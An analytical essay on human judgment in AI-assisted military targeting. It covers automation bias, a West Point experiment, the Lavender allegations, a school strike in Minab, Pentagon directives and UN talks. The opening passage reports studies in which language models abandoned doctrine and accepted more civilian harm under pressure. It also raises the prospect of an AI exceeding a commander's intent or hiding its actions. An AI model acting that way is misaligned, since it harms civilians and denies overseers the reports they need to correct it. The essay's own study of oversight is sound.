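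The evidence on restraint is thinner and less encouraging. Li and colleagues found that when one side was more than three times as strong as the other, models often dropped accepted military doctrine and recommended retreating too soon or making attacks that could not succeed. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, models accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Neither study measured whether a model stays within a commander's intent, but a commander would most need it to do so under pressures like these. A subordinate who exceeds his authority may hit something his commander meant to protect, and one who hides what he is doing denies her the report she needs to correct him.

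Human subordinates have failed in both ways. Steinmetz ignored Moltke's plan in 1870, and Guderian hid from his superiors how far he had advanced in 1940. Armies responded to such men by limiting their freedom, watching them more closely or, less wisely, rewarding them when they won. A commander could likewise start a machine on small tasks and give it more freedom as it proved reliable. She would need to start again after each major software update, because the earlier record would belong to the previous version.

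## What is left of human judgment in current targeting practice and policy?

The Pentagon says a person still makes every decision to strike, even when software has found the target. American policy is much less specific about what that person must check before approving a strike, and the newest targeting doctrine describes future machines that start an action while people watch. An officer can therefore follow the rules while exercising very little judgment. How much she exercises depends on how many targets she must review, how long she has for each, and whether she would notice a wrong one.

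### How approval becomes a formality

Software lets a small staff propose many targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the invasion of Iraq. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. It helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

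The people who approve targets don't speed up in the same way. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to check a target thoroughly by comparing recent images, reading the casualty estimate and asking where the intelligence came from. She can check 36 targets in a 12-hour shift. If the software sends her 200, she has 3.6 minutes for each, and the army would need six officers to check them all properly.

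Haste makes people miss all kinds of errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, adds more. An officer may act on wrong advice from the software (an error of commission) or overlook a danger because the software gave no warning (an error of omission). Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

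Better software can weaken the human check and still reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose one system gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and its wary users catch half of those errors, so 50 wrong attacks go ahead. A better system gets only 20 wrong and its trusting users catch two, so 18 go ahead. Civilians are safer with the second system, but its users contribute almost nothing to that safety. If the enemy finds a way to fool the software, those users are unlikely to notice.

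They may also lose the skill they would need. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study of doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to help them find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in about 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before they started using AI. The patients before and after were different people, so something else may explain part of the drop. Targeting staff could be more or less vulnerable than doctors, and a lieutenant who has never searched an image herself would not have learned the skill in the first place. An army could have its analysts regularly find targets without help, much as airlines have pilots practise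 flying by hand.

A low rejection rate doesn't prove that approval is a formality, because the proposals may all be good. A headquarters could test its reviewers by planting false targets during exercises and counting how many they reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags.

### Cadets, students and a faulty adviser

Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias by asking people to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser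 either as extensively tested or as still being tested, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could find the answer from the picture.

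| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which the person followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row matters most for targeting because it shows what people did when the machine made a mistake. The cadets were less than half as likely to go along with the mistake.

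One reason may be that the public scored only 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing may as well take advice. The cadets still did better in the third row's estimates, which adjust for practice scores, age, sex and experience of AI. But they also differed from the public in nationality, in the year they took the test and in their military education as a whole, so the experiment can't show that lessons about AI made the difference.

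The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That behaviour would be sensible in an army that describes its testing honestly, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

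The last row is doubtful evidence for the paper's claim that people often reject good advice, because it counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer. The 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). Since the advice was right or wrong at random, only about half of it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer. The figure therefore seems to include many cadets who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree, and had nothing to change.

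The experiment was also unlike work in a wartime headquarters. Its adviser was wrong about half the time, while an army would buy a system that was usually right and so more likely to make its users complacent. The cadets saw ten pictures in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. The design couldn't test errors of omission. The results are still encouraging, because they suggest that susceptibility to bad advice varies between groups and that training might reduce it.

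### Lavender

The best-known allegations that human approval of targets was a formality concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. According to the officers, Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it even though a sample check had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the reports said that reviewers often checked little more than whether the target was a man. The officers also said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and that it had on occasion accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

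At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. A reviewer who confirmed only that the target was male would have caught very few of these errors.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm it was lawful. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

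In both accounts, the database existed and intelligence staff used it when they identified targets. The accounts differ on whether it rated people and how carefully anyone checked the results. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024 and attribute the errors to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. But they make these claims in a footnote and did not investigate the question themselves.

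The thresholds have stronger support than the approval times. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after the attack, and said it had followed the law.

If the threshold for civilian deaths was the main problem, slower approval would have saved fewer people than it seems. An officer could spend an hour confirming that a man was a junior militant, find that fifteen neighbours were asleep in the building, and still be within her orders if she approved the strike. However well she judged who he was, the senior officers who set the limit would already have made the more important decision.

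### The school in Minab

During the 2026 war, a strike on the city of Minab in Iran hit a primary school next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

American forces reportedly relied heavily on Maven during the war, but that doesn't show that Maven or any other software had a part in this strike. Software might have proposed the building, or a person might have picked it from an old list that still showed it as part of the base. A weapon aimed at the base might also have missed. The announcement of an inquiry left these possibilities open, and each would call for a different remedy.

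To settle the matter, investigators would need to know who or what first listed the building as a target, how old the images were, and whether anyone compared them with a public map. They would also need to know what the approving officer saw on her screen and how long she looked at it. If she dismissed a warning that the identification was uncertain, she would be partly at fault. If the software gave the identification a high confidence rating but showed her no evidence she could check, most of the blame would belong to the people who designed the procedure.

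Several targeting experts think more software could prevent some strikes of this kind. One suggestion is to compare targets automatically with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might also have saved the hospital in Kunduz. It would help less where the map was wrong or the school was new, and it would work only if somebody had time to look at the flags.

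### What American rules ask of the person deciding

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a design requirement, and it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each target. When this version was released, Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as one that "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

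The directive is more specific about testing and controls. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator what she must do and what the system will do. People who use these weapons must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and their rules of engagement.

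Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development begins, and three have to approve it again before troops receive it. Exemptions include supervised defences that shoot down missiles attacking a crewed ship, and semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets. An officer who approves a target proposed by software every few seconds may still count as selecting the targets. The weapons she uses would then be exempt from the senior review, while an autonomous weapon that hunted for submarines in an empty stretch of ocean would need both approvals.

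*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points to a related gap. It argues that people picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, when the decision to strike may come from software that commands many of them. It proposes that the directive cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would bring more systems under review, but it wouldn't cover software that waits for human approval, even if that approval is perfunctory.

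On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year, so the 2023 wording may have changed. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It doesn't use the phrase "human judgment", but it requires AI systems to be controllable, defined as letting people monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. It also holds commanders accountable, but the relevant sentence refers to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not to the choice of targets.

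The White House memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and had taken coercive measures against Anthropic for refusing. Suppliers now have less room to impose stricter limits by contract, so limits on the use of their models depend more on the government's own rules.

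### From approving to watching

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV reports that the document says that in current systems "a human initiates actions". It also foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. These passages come from a chapter about the future and don't authorise such systems now. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI, and says that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement.

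The change from approving to monitoring would alter what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer who approves strikes has to take an urgent call, the strikes are delayed. If she is only monitoring, the machine keeps attacking, and any strike she would have stopped goes ahead. Her mistakes would mostly be errors of omission, which the West Point experiment couldn't measure. Monitoring is still the better choice in some settings, such as on a ship facing a dozen missiles, where waiting for twelve approvals could sink the ship. A headquarters choosing buildings in a city is rarely under such time pressure.

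In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed rules that would make the directive's phrase more specific. As the Arms Control Association describes them, people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though the committee didn't include a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

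These rules concern what the person must be able to do. They don't set a minimum time for a decision, limit how many targets one officer may approve, or require her to see the evidence behind a recommendation. Investigators could still use the records to learn whether approvals took 20 seconds or 20 minutes, if the system logged the times. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and gave much of the responsibility for testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

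The committee's draft, which is not law, largely follows a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, that the Republican majority accepted. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027. That should help the rules pass if they still need votes by then.

The Pentagon has had trouble following its existing guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, reports that four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible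 AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after troops began using it. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

Ten projects are too few to represent all 300. The staffing figures are better evidence, because they concern the whole department. The office that helps to teach these principles had filled three of its ten approved posts by February. The auditors recommended fixing the shortage and defining the duties of the office that oversees AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

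*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters under a four-star officer to take charge of the military's scattered drone programmes, with initial operations due by October 2027. Its stated mission is to build uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. Somebody will have to decide how many machines each operator can supervise, and a command judged on speed and cost will be tempted to choose a high number.

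### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews, a group of government experts will draft the text and recommend what legal force it should have, possibly that of a binding protocol.

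Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to go further and start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of opposing stronger language, and blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week. Both countries are developing such weapons and want fewer restrictions on them. In earlier talks, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, while the United States preferred guidance that wasn't legally binding.

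The states resisting a treaty are partly protecting their own interests, but they also have a serious argument. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a ban written in 2026 might rule out machines that later prove more careful than soldiers. But a general duty to obey the law doesn't settle who must decide, or what they must know, when no person chooses the particular target. The states seeking a treaty want to settle those questions before armies depend on the weapons.

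The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and on those that target people directly. Since 2021 it has suggested limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and with a person able to step in. Under this proposal, a commander could still use a machine against incoming missiles at sea, but she would have to leave it to a soldier to judge which people at a checkpoint were dangerous. Without the limit to military objects, a weapon could attack any suspicious car and kill the people inside without formally targeting them.

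The month before, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations, which a committee of the UN General Assembly approved. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind two of the countries most likely to build such weapons, though it might make it harder for both countries to sell the weapons or use them alongside allies who had signed.

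An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would also give little guidance to the officer with 200 proposals on her screen. In the provisional text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, the experts do tell states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". If governments applied those words to software that only recommends targets, they would have to find out how often officers approve wrong targets.
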